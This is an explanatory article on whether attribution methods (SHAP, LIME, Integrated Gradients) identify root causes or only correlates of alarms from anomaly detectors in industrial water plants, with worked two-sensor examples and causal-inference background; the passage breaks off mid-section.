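# Do SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients find the cause of an anomaly, or only what correlates with it?

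## Alarms in industrial plants and two meanings of "cause"

SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients are attribution methods, which divide a machine-learning model's output among its inputs. In an industrial plant, the model may be an anomaly detector trained on records of normal operation. It gives each new set of readings an anomaly score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. After an alarm, operators want to know which sensor or valve someone tampered with, and an attribution method ranks the detector's inputs by how much they contributed to the score. Whether the top-ranked input is the cause of the anomaly depends largely on what "cause" means.

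### A water plant and its detector

An industrial control system runs a physical process in a loop. Sensors measure the process, controllers compute commands from the measurements, and actuators such as pumps and valves carry out the commands, which changes what the sensors measure next. Much of the research on anomaly detection uses the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, a small working plant that purifies about 19 litres of water a minute. Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017), in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, describe its six stages. Raw water enters a tank, receives chemicals, passes through ultrafiltration membranes and then under ultraviolet lamps that destroy leftover chlorine. Reverse osmosis then removes inorganic impurities, and the last stage stores the product. Inoue, Yamagata and colleagues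 (2017), in *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning*, count 25 sensors and 26 actuators, which a central log records once a second, so each record contains 51 numbers.

In the component names, LIT means a level sensor, FIT a flow meter, MV a motorised valve and P a pump, and the first digit gives the stage. In stage 1, valve MV101 lets water into the raw-water tank, FIT101 measures the inflow, LIT101 measures the level and pump P101 sends water onward. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (Adepu and Mathur, 2018) gives the control rules. The controller opens MV101 when the level falls to a low mark and closes it at a high mark. It switches P101 on and off according to LIT301, the level sensor of a tank downstream in stage 3.

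Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) describe how a typical detector for such a plant works in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*. The detector takes a window of past readings and predicts the next value x̂ⱼ of every variable j. When the real reading xⱼ arrives, it computes a squared error for each variable, sⱼ = (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)², and adds up or averages these errors to get the anomaly score. In their tests, they used a window of 50 readings and set the threshold so that 99.95% of the scores on held-out normal data fell below it. That still leaves one normal reading in 2,000 above the threshold, or about one every half hour at one reading a second if they were spread evenly.

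Training uses only normal data because recordings of attacks are scarce. Some other detectors compute the score by compressing a set of readings, reconstructing it and measuring how far the result is from the original. Others measure how improbable the readings are under a model of normal operation. Inoue and colleagues' detector does this by adding up one "outlier factor" per sensor and actuator.

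In each case the output is a single number for the whole plant, and a sum of 51 errors doesn't show which of them was large. Inoue and colleagues left the factors for individual components, and therefore the question of which component was responsible, to future work. The obvious fix is to rank the variables by their separate errors, largest first. This is called raw-error ranking, and it needs no attribution method. But as Takeishi and Kawahara (2020) point out in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, a normal variable can have a large error because a variable that usually moves with it is abnormal. Attribution methods may well share this weakness.

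### Which inputs raised the score, and what changed in the plant

One attack on SWaT, which Fung and colleagues examine, shows that an alarm can come well after the tampering that led to it. The attacker raised the reading of AIT504, a sensor for the conductivity of the purified water, to 16, and the reverse-osmosis stage shut down in response. The prediction error at AIT504 was too small to set off the alarm. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, after the rest of the plant had reacted and the errors of many other variables had grown.

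An operator who asks what caused the alarm could mean two things. One is which inputs made the detector's score high, and these include many variables that were reacting to the shutdown. The other is which component somebody changed, which was only AIT504. Both answers are correct, but the operator needs the second to know where to send a technician.

The first question is about the detector as a function, and it is the one attribution methods address (the next section shows how they compute their scores). Anyone who has the detector and the readings can work on it without knowing how water moves through the plant. The second question is about the plant, and the detector may not contain enough information to answer it. Takeishi and Kawahara write that rigorously localizing an anomaly requires a physical or causal model of the system, which is often missing in practice. Researchers therefore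 turn to anomaly interpretation, which Takeishi and Kawahara call a "relaxed problem". They divide the anomaly score among the inputs in a meaningful way and treat the result as a partial clue to the anomaly's location.

The relaxation is reasonable when one reading goes wrong and nothing else reacts, because the two answers then coincide. Takeishi and Kawahara's synthetic test is close to this ideal. They added noise to one randomly chosen variable in stored normal records, where the other variables could not react, and checked how high each method ranked that variable. They suspect that the simplest method, which scores each variable separately, did well in some of these tests because the noise was independent of everything else in the data. In a running plant, a disturbance in one variable may also change others.

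Two more recent papers describe the same gap. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) warns of a "symptom-as-cause" trap in methods that rank variables by how strongly they deviate, and it counts SHAP among these methods. *From Graphs to Gradients* (Evangelatos, Diou and colleagues, 2026) objects that a different explanation tool, used for neural networks on graphs, explains the trained model and not the system that produced the data.

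### Causal terms, with a tank, a valve and a flow meter

Stating the second question exactly requires a few terms from causal inference, which stage 1 of SWaT can illustrate. While the inlet valve is open, the flow meter shows a positive number and the tank fills. When the valve closes, the flow reading drops to zero and the level stops rising. The flow reading and the rise in level are therefore correlated, and each helps to predict the other, but neither produces the other. Both depend on the valve, which is their common driver, a variable that changes several sensor readings at once.

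Industrial plants have many common drivers, which are causes that change several readings at once. Adepu and Mathur mention one in stage 3 of SWaT, where a pressure drop of more than 0.4 bar across the membranes starts a cleaning cycle. Goh and colleagues list several valves, a pump and a flow meter that belong to this cycle. Their readings all change together, although none of them drives the others.

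An intervention can show whether one variable drives another or merely moves with it. It sets a variable to a value from outside, written do(X = x). If an operator sees a flow reading of zero, the valve is very probably closed. But if a technician disconnects the meter and feeds a zero into its signal line, which is do(flow reading = 0), the valve is no more likely to be closed than before, and the tank goes on filling. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) defines the operation as surgery on a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The intervention deletes every arrow that points into X, replaces X's usual mechanism with the constant x and leaves the rest of the diagram alone. Variables downstream of X, meaning those further along the arrows from it, respond to the intervention, and variables upstream do not.

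A structural causal model (SCM) adds an equation for every variable in the graph. The equation gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term, the part that those causes leave unexplained. For the tank, with k counting seconds and the valve coded as 1 for open and 0 for closed, a simple version has five equations:

- inflow(k) = 2.5 × valve(k) + N₁(k)
- flow reading(k) = inflow(k) + N₂(k)
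- level(k+1) = level(k) + α × (inflow(k) − outflow(k)) + N₃(k)
- level reading(k) = level(k) + N₄(k)
- valve(k+1) = control rule applied to level reading(k) and valve(k), + N₅(k+1)

The figure of 2.5 is made up for illustration. The level equation is the one Adepu and Mathur use for the tank, with a noise term added; α converts a flow into a change of level. N₅ is zero as long as the valve follows the controller's commands. The true inflow and the true level appear in the model but not in the plant's log, which holds only the readings. The valve and the level affect each other, and a standard causal graph may not contain such a loop. The time index removes the loop from the graph, because the level in one second affects the valve only in the next. Estimating such a graph from data is harder, and Evangelatos and colleagues consider it often impractical in large plants with feedback and unmeasured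 variables.

Suppose the detector raises an alarm. The valve was open a second ago and the detector predicts a flow reading of 2.5, but the meter shows 0, so the squared error at the flow meter is 6.25. If an attacker falsified the meter, N₂ is −2.5, far outside its normal range, and every other noise term is ordinary. If the attacker instead shut the valve, N₅ is −1, N₂ is ordinary, and the meter correctly shows that no water is coming in. The error at the flow meter is the same in both cases. But the root cause, the variable whose own mechanism was disturbed, is the meter in the first case and the valve in the second, where the meter is only a downstream variable.

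### False readings that become real

The two cases also differ physically. Falsifying a flow reading does not itself change the flow of water, whereas closing a valve stops it. But attacks can't be sorted cleanly into false readings and physical changes, because a controller that acts on a false reading changes the process physically, just as a person turning the valve by hand would.

Adepu and Mathur describe an attack of this kind on the raw-water tank. The attacker fixes the level reading LIT101 at 790 mm while the inlet valve is closed and the pump is off. In the model, this is do(level reading = 790), which cuts the arrow from the true level to the reading but leaves the arrow from the reading to the valve intact. Stage 3 then runs low on water, so the controller starts pump P101 and the tank begins to empty. Because the reading stays at 790 mm, it never falls to the low mark at which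 the controller would open the inlet. Eventually the pump runs dry, grows noisy, and will overheat unless somebody steps in. LIT101 shows a steady, plausible value throughout the attack. The reading that stands out is from FIT201, the flow meter after the pump, which correctly drops to zero.

Not every false reading spreads like this. In the five equations above, nothing depends on the flow reading, so falsifying it affects no other variable. Goh and colleagues list other flow meters whose readings do feed a controller: FIT201 for the chemical dosing pumps and FIT401 for the ultraviolet unit. How far an attack spreads depends on how the plant uses the falsified reading, which can't be determined from the reading alone.

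The effects can also outlast the tampering. In one SWaT attack, the experimenters held LIT101 at 700 mm for 12 minutes with the outlet pump shut off to make the tank overflow. Goh and colleagues report that the disturbance continued over the next hour and the data settled only after nearly two hours.

### Recorded attacks and how to score a ranking

Recordings like these let researchers check a ranking, because the experimenters intervened themselves and wrote down what they changed. The component they changed, called the manipulated variable, serves as the ground truth. Three collections of such recordings appear repeatedly in the research.

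The main SWaT recording covers eleven days, seven of normal operation and four with attacks. Counts of the attacks vary. iTrust, the university's cyber-security centre, lists 41 on its data page, *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*. Inoue and colleagues explain that five of these had no effect on the plant's physical state, and that in 26 of the remaining 36 the attacker changed a single point in a single stage. Fung and colleagues use 32 attacks and split those that changed several components at once, giving 43 separate manipulations.

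WADI, a water-distribution testbed at the same centre, has more than twice as many variables. According to iTrust's *Water Distribution (WaDi)*, the recording covers 123 sensors and actuators over fourteen normal days and two days with 15 attacks. Fung and colleagues take 24 manipulations from these attacks. The third collection comes from a simulator of the Tennessee Eastman process, an anonymised chemical plant. In each run, Fung and colleagues simulated 40 hours, changed one sensor or actuator, and let the process respond. Of 100 runs, 11 ended in a shutdown that prevented data collection, leaving 89.

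A ranking is useful to an operator if the manipulated variable is near the top. Fung and colleagues asked seven people who work with industrial control systems to rate hypothetical lists from 1 (not at all useful) to 5. A list of ten components that omitted the manipulated one in 5% of attacks scored 4.29, and the same list with 40% omissions scored 1.57. A list of all 34 components in their data, which cannot omit the manipulated one, scored only 2.43. Seven people is a tiny sample, but it is easy to understand why operators would prefer a short list that seldom omits the manipulated component.

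Top-k accuracy measures this directly. It is the share of attacks in which the manipulated variable is among the k highest-ranked ones. Mishra and colleagues report a similar measure for k = 3, 5 and 10 because operators inspect only the first few candidates. These percentages mean little unless they are compared with chance. A random ordering of n variables puts a given one among the first k with probability k/n. For SWaT's 51 variables, that is 5.9% for the top 3, 9.8% for the top 5 and 19.6% for the top 10. For WADI's 123 variables, it is only 8.1% for the top 10, so the same top-10 score is further above chance there. The chance level rises when an attack manipulates several variables and a hit on any of them counts as success. If two of 51 variables are manipulated, it is 18.8% for the top 5. Mishra and colleagues avoid this inflation by giving each manipulated sensor an equal share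 of the credit.

Fung and colleagues propose a second measure, AvgRank, which is the manipulated variable's rank divided by the number of variables, averaged over all attacks. Lower is better, and random ranking gives about 0.5. The division allows comparison between plants of different sizes, but the same score means a longer list for the operator in a larger plant. An AvgRank of 0.2 is about tenth place in SWaT and about 25th in WADI. AvgRank also doesn't show how much the rank varies between attacks. A method that ranks the manipulated SWaT variable first in half of the attacks and 26th in the other half has an AvgRank of 0.26, the same as a method that always ranks it 13th or 14th, but the first method has a top-5 accuracy of 50% and the second has zero.

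## How the three methods turn an alarm into a ranking of sensors

LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients each return one number per input, and the sensors are ranked from the largest number to the smallest. The methods compute these numbers differently and can rank different sensors first for the same alarm. An example with two sensors is small enough to work through by hand with all three methods.

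### Two flow meters and one score

Water flows through a pipe past a flow meter, X. Further along, a side stream joins the pipe, and a second meter, Y, measures the combined flow. Both meters report deviations from their normal average, so a reading of 0 is an average one. In normal operation, X follows a normal distribution with variance 1. So does the side stream, N, which varies independently of X. The second meter shows their sum:

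Y = X + N

This small structural causal model has one arrow, from X to Y, and N is the noise term of Y. The variance of Y is 1 + 1 = 2.

An attacker opens a valve upstream and forces the flow at X to 2, written do(X = 2). The side stream is at 1, an ordinary value, so the second meter, Y, shows 3. X is the root cause. Y is only a downstream variable, because it still shows the sum of the two flows.

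The detector squares each reading, divides it by that sensor's normal variance and adds up the results:

score = x² + y²/2

Readings of 2 and 3 give a score of 4 + 4.5 = 8.5. In normal operation each term averages 1, so the score averages 2. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses a threshold below 8.5. A real threshold would be above 8.5, because about 3% of normal readings score more than that. Ranking the sensors by their own terms, without any attribution method, puts Y first.

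### LIME fits a linear model near the readings

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a way to explain single outputs of any model. The method needs no access to the model's inner workings, only the ability to run it on new inputs. It approximates the model near one input with a linear function, which is simple enough for a person to read. For an alarm, the procedure has four steps:

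1. Make many slightly altered copies of the readings and run the detector on each.
2. Give each copy z a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the real readings and σ is a width that the user chooses. Close copies count more.
3. Find the linear function g that minimises the weighted error Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where f is the detector's score, using at most K of the inputs.
4. Report the coefficients of g, which are its slopes.

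Ribeiro and colleagues choose the K inputs with the lasso, a kind of regression that sets small coefficients to zero, and then fit the slopes by least squares.

In the example, the altered copies are points scattered around (2, 3). Near that point, x² rises at a rate of 4 per unit of x, and y²/2 at a rate of 3 per unit of y. LIME's slopes are therefore 4 for X and 3 for Y, so LIME ranks X first.

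X is the right answer, but LIME ranks it first by luck. A slope measures how fast the score would change if the reading moved a little further, not how much of the present 8.5 comes from that reading. Slopes also depend on the units. Many analysts express each reading in standard deviations before training a detector, as Takeishi and Kawahara did with their data. In those units, Y's reading is 3/√2, or about 2.12, and its slope is about 4.24, while X's slope remains 4. Y would then rank first, although neither the plant nor the score has changed.

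The result also depends on which random copies are sampled, so two runs on the same alarm can give different slopes. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes several sources of uncertainty in fitting LIME's linear model. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model being explained curves strongly even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the linear function fits the altered copies and showing that measurement to the user.

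For texts and images, LIME instead deletes words or greys out patches, so that each part is either present or absent. The equivalent for a sensor is to keep its reading or replace it with a reference value. With 0 as the reference value, the detector's score is 0 with both readings replaced, 4 with only X kept, 4.5 with only Y kept and 8.5 with both kept. A linear function fits these four values exactly, with coefficients of 4 for X and 4.5 for Y, so this version of LIME ranks Y first. It is also close to how SHAP works.

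### SHAP averages over subsets of sensors

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). SHAP applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs and the gain is its output.

The calculation needs a value v(S) for every subset S of the sensors. This is the detector's average score when the sensors in S keep their actual readings and the rest take readings drawn from normal data. In the example there are four subsets:

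| Sensors that keep their readings | Average score |
|---|---|
| neither | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| X only | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Y only | 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 |
| X and Y | 4 + 4.5 = 8.5 |

Restoring the actual reading of X raises the average score by 3, whether Y is already restored (from 5.5 to 8.5) or not (from 2 to 5). Restoring Y raises it by 3.5 in either order. The SHAP values are therefore 3 for X and 3.5 for Y, and Y ranks first.

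In most detectors, the increase depends on which other readings are already in place. SHAP then takes a weighted average over all subsets S that do not contain sensor i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of sensors and |S| is the number in the subset S. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain the weight as the probability that exactly the sensors in S come before sensor i when sensors join one at a time in random order. The SHAP value is therefore the average increase from adding sensor i, taken over all possible orders.

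Lundberg and Lee show that, if the inputs to a linear model are independent, the SHAP value of each input is w × (reading − average reading), where w is the input's coefficient. LIME would report w alone. A sensor with a large coefficient and a near-average reading would therefore rank high under LIME but get a SHAP value near zero.

The Shapley values in the table are marginal, meaning that each missing reading is drawn from normal data regardless of the readings that are kept. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional values, for which the missing readings are drawn from normal data that match the kept ones, and use marginal values as an approximation. Researchers disagree about which is right, and the next section covers this dispute.

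An exact calculation is impossible for a whole plant. SWaT's 51 variables have 2⁵¹ subsets, about 2.3 quadrillion. KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets instead. It codes each subset as a row of ones (reading kept) and zeros (reading replaced), and fits a linear function of this code to the average scores. This is LIME's regression with a particular weight for a subset that keeps k of n readings:

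weight = (n − 1) / [ (number of subsets of size k) × k × (n − k) ]

Subsets that keep just one reading, or all but one, receive the largest finite weights. The empty and full subsets have infinite weight, so the fit must match both exactly (2 and 8.5 in the example). Lundberg and Lee prove that, when all subsets are included, the coefficients of this regression are the Shapley values. LIME's own weights do not generally produce them. Takeishi and Kawahara sampled 2n + 2,048 subsets for n variables in their experiments, as the SHAP software recommends, which would be 2,150 subsets for 51 variables.

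### Integrated Gradients adds up slopes along a line

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how a method based on slopes can miss an input's contribution. Its example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so a slope-based method gives the input no credit, although the input alone raised the output from 0 to 1. The same problem would arise with a detector whose score levels off for extreme readings.

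Integrated Gradients avoids it by collecting slopes along the whole way from a baseline to the actual input. The user picks baseline readings x′ and draws a straight line from them to the readings x. The method computes the gradient, which is the list of slopes for all inputs, at points along the line. For each input, it averages the slopes and multiplies the average by the distance that the input travelled:

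IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ slope of f in direction i at x′ + α(x − x′) ] dα

In the example, with (0, 0) as the baseline, the readings at a fraction α of the way along the line are 2α and 3α. The slope for X is 2x = 4α, which averages 2 over the line, and X changes by 2, so its attribution is 4. The slope for Y is y = 3α, which averages 1.5, and Y changes by 3, so its attribution is 4.5 and it again ranks first.

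A computer approximates the integral with a sum over m points. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the exact value. With their formula and 20 points, the example gives 4.2 and 4.725, which are 5% too high. With 200 points, the number that Fung and colleagues use for plant detectors, the error falls to 0.5%. Unlike LIME and KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients needs access to the detector's gradients, which an operator who buys a closed product may not have.

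Integrated Gradients gives each sensor one point more than SHAP did, entirely because the two methods use different reference readings. The baseline (0, 0) scores 0, while the normal data used for SHAP score 2 on average. Fung and colleagues also test a variant called expected gradients, which draws many baselines from normal data and averages over them. In the example, it gives the sensors 3 and 3.5, the same as SHAP.

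For other functions, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value disagree even when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of its two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, the output is 1. Integrated Gradients gives all of it to the first input, because that input is the smaller one along the whole straight line from the baseline, so only its changes affect the output. The Shapley value gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

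### What completeness guarantees

The attributions of Integrated Gradients add up to the output at the actual readings minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. In the example, 4 + 4.5 = 8.5 − 0. SHAP's attributions add up to the output at the actual readings minus the average normal output, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. Here, 3 + 3.5 = 8.5 − 2. LIME's slopes don't have this kind of property, and their sum of 7 doesn't correspond to anything in the example.

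Completeness lets us read the attributions as shares of the score and check the calculation. If they do not add up, Sundararajan and colleagues advise using more points along the line. But completeness constrains only the total, so assigning the whole 8.5 to either X or Y would satisfy it.

Sarpong and Commey use the product of two inputs, f = x₁ × x₂, to show how much the attributions can vary while their total stays correct. Both inputs are 1, so the output is 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input one half. With a baseline of (1, 0), only the second input changes along the line, so it receives everything. The attributions add up to 1 in both cases, and Sarpong and Commey regard both results as valid for different comparisons.

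Further requirements narrow down the possible divisions. Lundberg and Lee prove that, once the values v(S) are fixed, only the Shapley value satisfies local accuracy, gives missing inputs zero, and never lowers an input's value when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offers four other sets of requirements that single out the method within a class of attribution methods.

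These requirements concern how to divide a function's output among its inputs. They don't cover what caused the input values, so proving that only one method meets them is no evidence that its top-ranked sensor is the root cause. One requirement can even keep a method from finding the root cause, because it makes Integrated Gradients and marginal SHAP give zero to any input the detector ignores. If the detector in the example scored only y²/2, X would receive zero, even though the attacker raised the score by changing X.

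### Adapting the methods to a plant detector

The example has a single score and two inputs. A detector that predicts the next value of 51 variables from a window of past readings has 51 outputs and many more inputs, so the analyst must make several choices before running any of the methods.

One choice is which output to explain. The LIME and SHAP software that Fung and colleagues used requires a model with one output. Following earlier work, they therefore picked the sensor with the largest prediction error and explained the detector's output for that sensor alone. With Integrated Gradients and the other gradient methods, they explained the mean squared error over all variables. If SHAP and the gradient methods rank the sensors differently, it may be partly because they explain different quantities.

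Explaining only the sensor with the largest error can also leave out the root cause. In the example, that sensor is Y, and its term, y²/2, does not contain x, so every method gives X a score of zero. If a detector predicts Y from past readings of X, X can get a nonzero score. But the explanation still starts from the sensor that deviated most, which may only have reacted to the root cause.

The detector's input is a window of 50 readings for each of 51 variables, and an attribution method assigns a number to each of these 2,550 inputs. The newest readings are not inputs, because the detector only compares them with its predictions. Raw-error ranking is based on those newest readings, but the attribution methods cover only the 50 seconds before them, which contain hardly any trace of tampering that has just begun.

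To rank sensors, the analyst has to turn each sensor's 50 numbers into one. Adding them up preserves completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues add up attributions over groups of inputs this way for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. In one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms account for 46% of the prediction and all other pairs for −3%. But positive and negative values cancel in a plain sum, so a sensor with +3 in one second and −3 in the next ends up with 0. Adding absolute values gives 6 instead, but then the totals no longer match the score.

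Another way is to keep or replace a sensor's whole window of readings at once. Fung and colleagues do this in two "counterfactual" methods. One inserts a sensor's actual readings into otherwise average data and records how much the error rises. The other replaces the sensor's readings with average ones and records how much the error falls. SHAP could also treat each sensor's window as one player, which would reduce the number of players from 2,550 to 51.

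A negative attribution means that the reading lowered the anomaly score. Takeishi and Kawahara got better results when they treated only positive values as evidence of an anomaly than when they ignored the sign, though they advise testing this for each application.

The last choice, the baseline, may be the hardest. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image, because it contains no objects and the model's output for it is close to zero. A plant has no equivalent, since a reading of zero can mean an empty tank or a stopped pump. Fung and colleagues use each variable's average over normal operation, but the plant may never be in that average state. For example, a valve that is always either closed (0) or open (1), and is open 70% of the time, has an average position of 0.7. Fung and colleagues suspect that no single baseline describes normal operation well.

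In the two-sensor example, changing the baseline can reverse the ranking. With the ordinary readings (0, 1.5) as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives X 4 points and Y about 3.4, so X ranks first.

Takeishi and Kawahara's experiments show how much the reference can matter in larger datasets. In one test, they altered one variable per record and measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the altered variable's rank, so a perfect score is 1. They ran KernelSHAP once with eight typical normal records as references and once with the eight normal records closest to the altered one. On a dataset with 166 variables, the score was 0.25 with the typical records and 0.84 with the closest ones. On another dataset, with 59 yes-or-no variables, it was 0.78 with the typical records and 0.09 with the closest ones. The detector was a mixture of normal distributions in both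 cases.

They therefore propose a reference that adapts to each alarm. To leave out a reading, their method replaces it with a nearby value that minimizes the anomaly score, holding the kept readings fixed. In the same two tests, this gave 0.95 and 0.83. It changes nothing important for the two flow meters. Each term is lowest at 0, so X gets almost exactly 4 and Y almost exactly 4.5.

### Saliency maps and LEMNA

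The tests on recorded attacks also use two other methods. One is the saliency map, which uses the gradient at the actual readings only. Fung and colleagues' version multiplies each reading by its slope. In the example, this gives 2 × 4 = 8 for X and 3 × 3 = 9 for Y. Y ranks first, and the total of 17 is twice the score, so the method lacks completeness. It needs no separate baseline, but the choice of zero point matters because a reading of 0 always gets a saliency of 0. It also gives no credit to a reading where the score has levelled off. It is faster than Integrated Gradients because it needs only one gradient calculation, compared with 200 in Fung and colleagues' version of that method.

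LEMNA was designed for security applications. Like LIME, it runs the model on altered copies of the input, fits a simpler model and reports its coefficients. LEMNA's simpler model combines several linear pieces, so it can follow a curved function more closely than LIME's. It also uses the fused lasso, a regression that favours similar coefficients for neighbouring inputs. This suits a time window, where one second's reading usually resembles the next. But the coefficients are still slopes, as in LIME, so they show sensitivity and depend on the units.

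### The same readings with the cause reversed

The results for the two flow meters can be set beside the information that each method used:

| Method | Information used besides the alarm readings | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (slopes) | detector's scores for altered readings | 4 | 3 |
| Marginal SHAP | detector's scores, normal readings | 3 | 3.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | detector's gradients, one baseline | 4 | 4.5 |
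| Saliency map | detector's gradient | 8 | 9 |

None of the three methods uses the equation Y = X + N or the arrow from X to Y. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) state this for marginal SHAP in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Marginal SHAP requires only the causal knowledge that the inputs determine the model's output, and it assumes nothing about which real quantities influence each other.

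Even with a better baseline, Integrated Gradients doesn't account for the effect of X on Y. If the attacker had left X at its average of 0, the side stream would still have been at 1, so Y would have shown 1 and the score would have been 0.5. The attack therefore added 8 points, all due to the change in X. Four came through the reading of X itself and four through its effect on Y. If an analyst somehow knew these undisturbed readings and used (0, 1) as the baseline, Integrated Gradients would give X and Y 4 points each, so the root cause would tie with a meter that only reacted.

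More normal data would not help either. Suppose that in a second plant Y drives X. Y has a variance of 2, and X = Y/2 + M, where M is an independent noise term with variance 1/2. In normal operation, the readings of the two plants have exactly the same joint distribution, so unlimited training data from either plant would produce the same detector. If an attacker forces Y to 3 when M is 0.5, an ordinary value, X shows 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. The readings are again 2 and 3, so the score is again 8.5 and all the attributions in the table stay the same. But the root cause in this plant is Y, so any ranking that puts one meter first is wrong in one of the two plants.

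## What SHAP's claim to be causal covers

Marginal SHAP doesn't use the arrow from X to Y, yet many researchers call it "interventional", a term from causal inference. In 2019, Janzing and colleagues gave the main argument for the name, which is that a model's inputs cause its output, so leaving out an input amounts to intervening on the model. The argument is sound for the detector, but it doesn't cover what causes an anomaly in the plant. Conditional SHAP, the usual alternative, doesn't find that cause either.

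### Leaving out a reading as an intervention

The two versions differ in how they fill in the readings that SHAP leaves out. Suppose an inlet valve is closed when the alarm comes, and SHAP keeps the valve's position but leaves out the flow reading. Marginal SHAP fills the gap with flow readings from all normal records, including those with the valve open. Conditional SHAP uses only the records in which the valve was closed, so the flow it fills in is close to zero. With f for the detector's score, x_S for the kept readings and R for the left-out ones, the two versions are:

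- marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, R) ]
- conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, R) | X_S = x_S ]

Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the inputs are independent of each other, which is rare in a plant.

Janzing and colleagues distinguish the real quantities from the numbers fed into the program. The two normally match, but an analyst could type in a different number without touching the plant. The program computes its output from the numbers it is given and nothing else, so they cause the output, and fixing some of them is an intervention, do(inputs in S = x_S). Setting an input from outside breaks its link with the other inputs. The others therefore keep their usual distribution, including their correlations with one another, and the result is exactly the marginal average. Janzing and colleagues conclude that Lundberg and Lee's marginal shortcut was correct, and that trying to improve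 SHAP by estimating the conditional average better is a mistake.

Their example is a model that copies its first input and ignores the second, f = x₁. Both inputs are either 0 or 1, each half of the time, and they always agree. When both are 1, the averages are:

| Inputs that keep their values | Conditional average | Marginal average |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| first only | 1 | 1 |
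| second only | 1 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when the second input is kept alone. In the conditional version, a second input of 1 implies that the first is also 1, so the average rises from 1/2 to 1. Adding the second input raises the average by 1/2 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes last, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 1/4. The first input also gets 1/4. The marginal version gives 1/2 to the first input and 0 to the second, which matches what the model computes.

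*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives a formula for how much credit conditional SHAP can assign to an input the model ignores. If a linear model uses only the second of two standardised inputs, with coefficient β, and the inputs have correlation ρ, conditional SHAP still assigns the first input (ρ/2) × β × its value.

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two versions numerically, using linear functions of simulated data and linear models fitted to smartphone motion data. They took the correct attribution to be the coefficient times the distance from the average reading, and marginal SHAP came closer to it. For a linear function, however, this formula is the marginal Shapley value, so the test can't establish which version is right. It does show how far the two can diverge.

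### The detector's inputs and the plant's variables

The argument covers only the program's inputs and output, and Janzing and colleagues remain "agnostic" about how the real quantities affect each other.

In the two-sensor example, do(X = 2) can therefore mean two different experiments. Marginal SHAP describes the first, in which an analyst enters 2 as the detector's first input and fills in the second input from normal records. This gives an average score of 5. The attacker carried out the second experiment by opening the upstream valve until the flow at X was 2. The flow at Y then rises as well, and the average score is 4 + (4 + 1)/2 = 6.5.

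Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, work out when a change to a model's input does reveal a cause in the real world. They switch one input from 0 to 1, hold the others fixed and average the change in the prediction over the data. A non-zero result identifies a direct cause of the predicted quantity under four conditions:

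- The independences in the data match those in the causal graph.
- The model has learned the true conditional probabilities.
- The data include every direct cause.
- No input is an effect of the predicted quantity.

A detector that forecasts the next reading meets the last condition, because past readings can't be effects of a later one. It will probably fail some of the others. For example, SWaT's log omits the true inflow and level, and sensors that always agree violate the first condition. When direct causes are missing from the data, Cheng and colleagues find that the test can pick out inputs that aren't causes, and in some cases it supports no causal conclusion. Even if all four conditions held, the test would show only what normally drives a variable, not which of those drivers someone had disturbed before a particular alarm.

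### Readings that the plant never produces

The main objection to marginal SHAP is that it feeds the model impossible inputs. Rozenfeld, who favours the marginal version, gives the example of a person under 16 with a driving licence. In a water plant, an impossible input could be a closed valve with water flowing through it. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional Shapley values, warns that the marginal version can mislead when inputs depend strongly on each other.

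This matters more for anomaly detectors than for most models, because a good detector gives its highest scores to exactly these combinations. The detector in the two-sensor example doesn't, because it scores each meter separately. A better one would also check whether the two readings fit together. Since y − x is the side stream, with a variance of 1, it could use this score:

score = x² + (y − x)²

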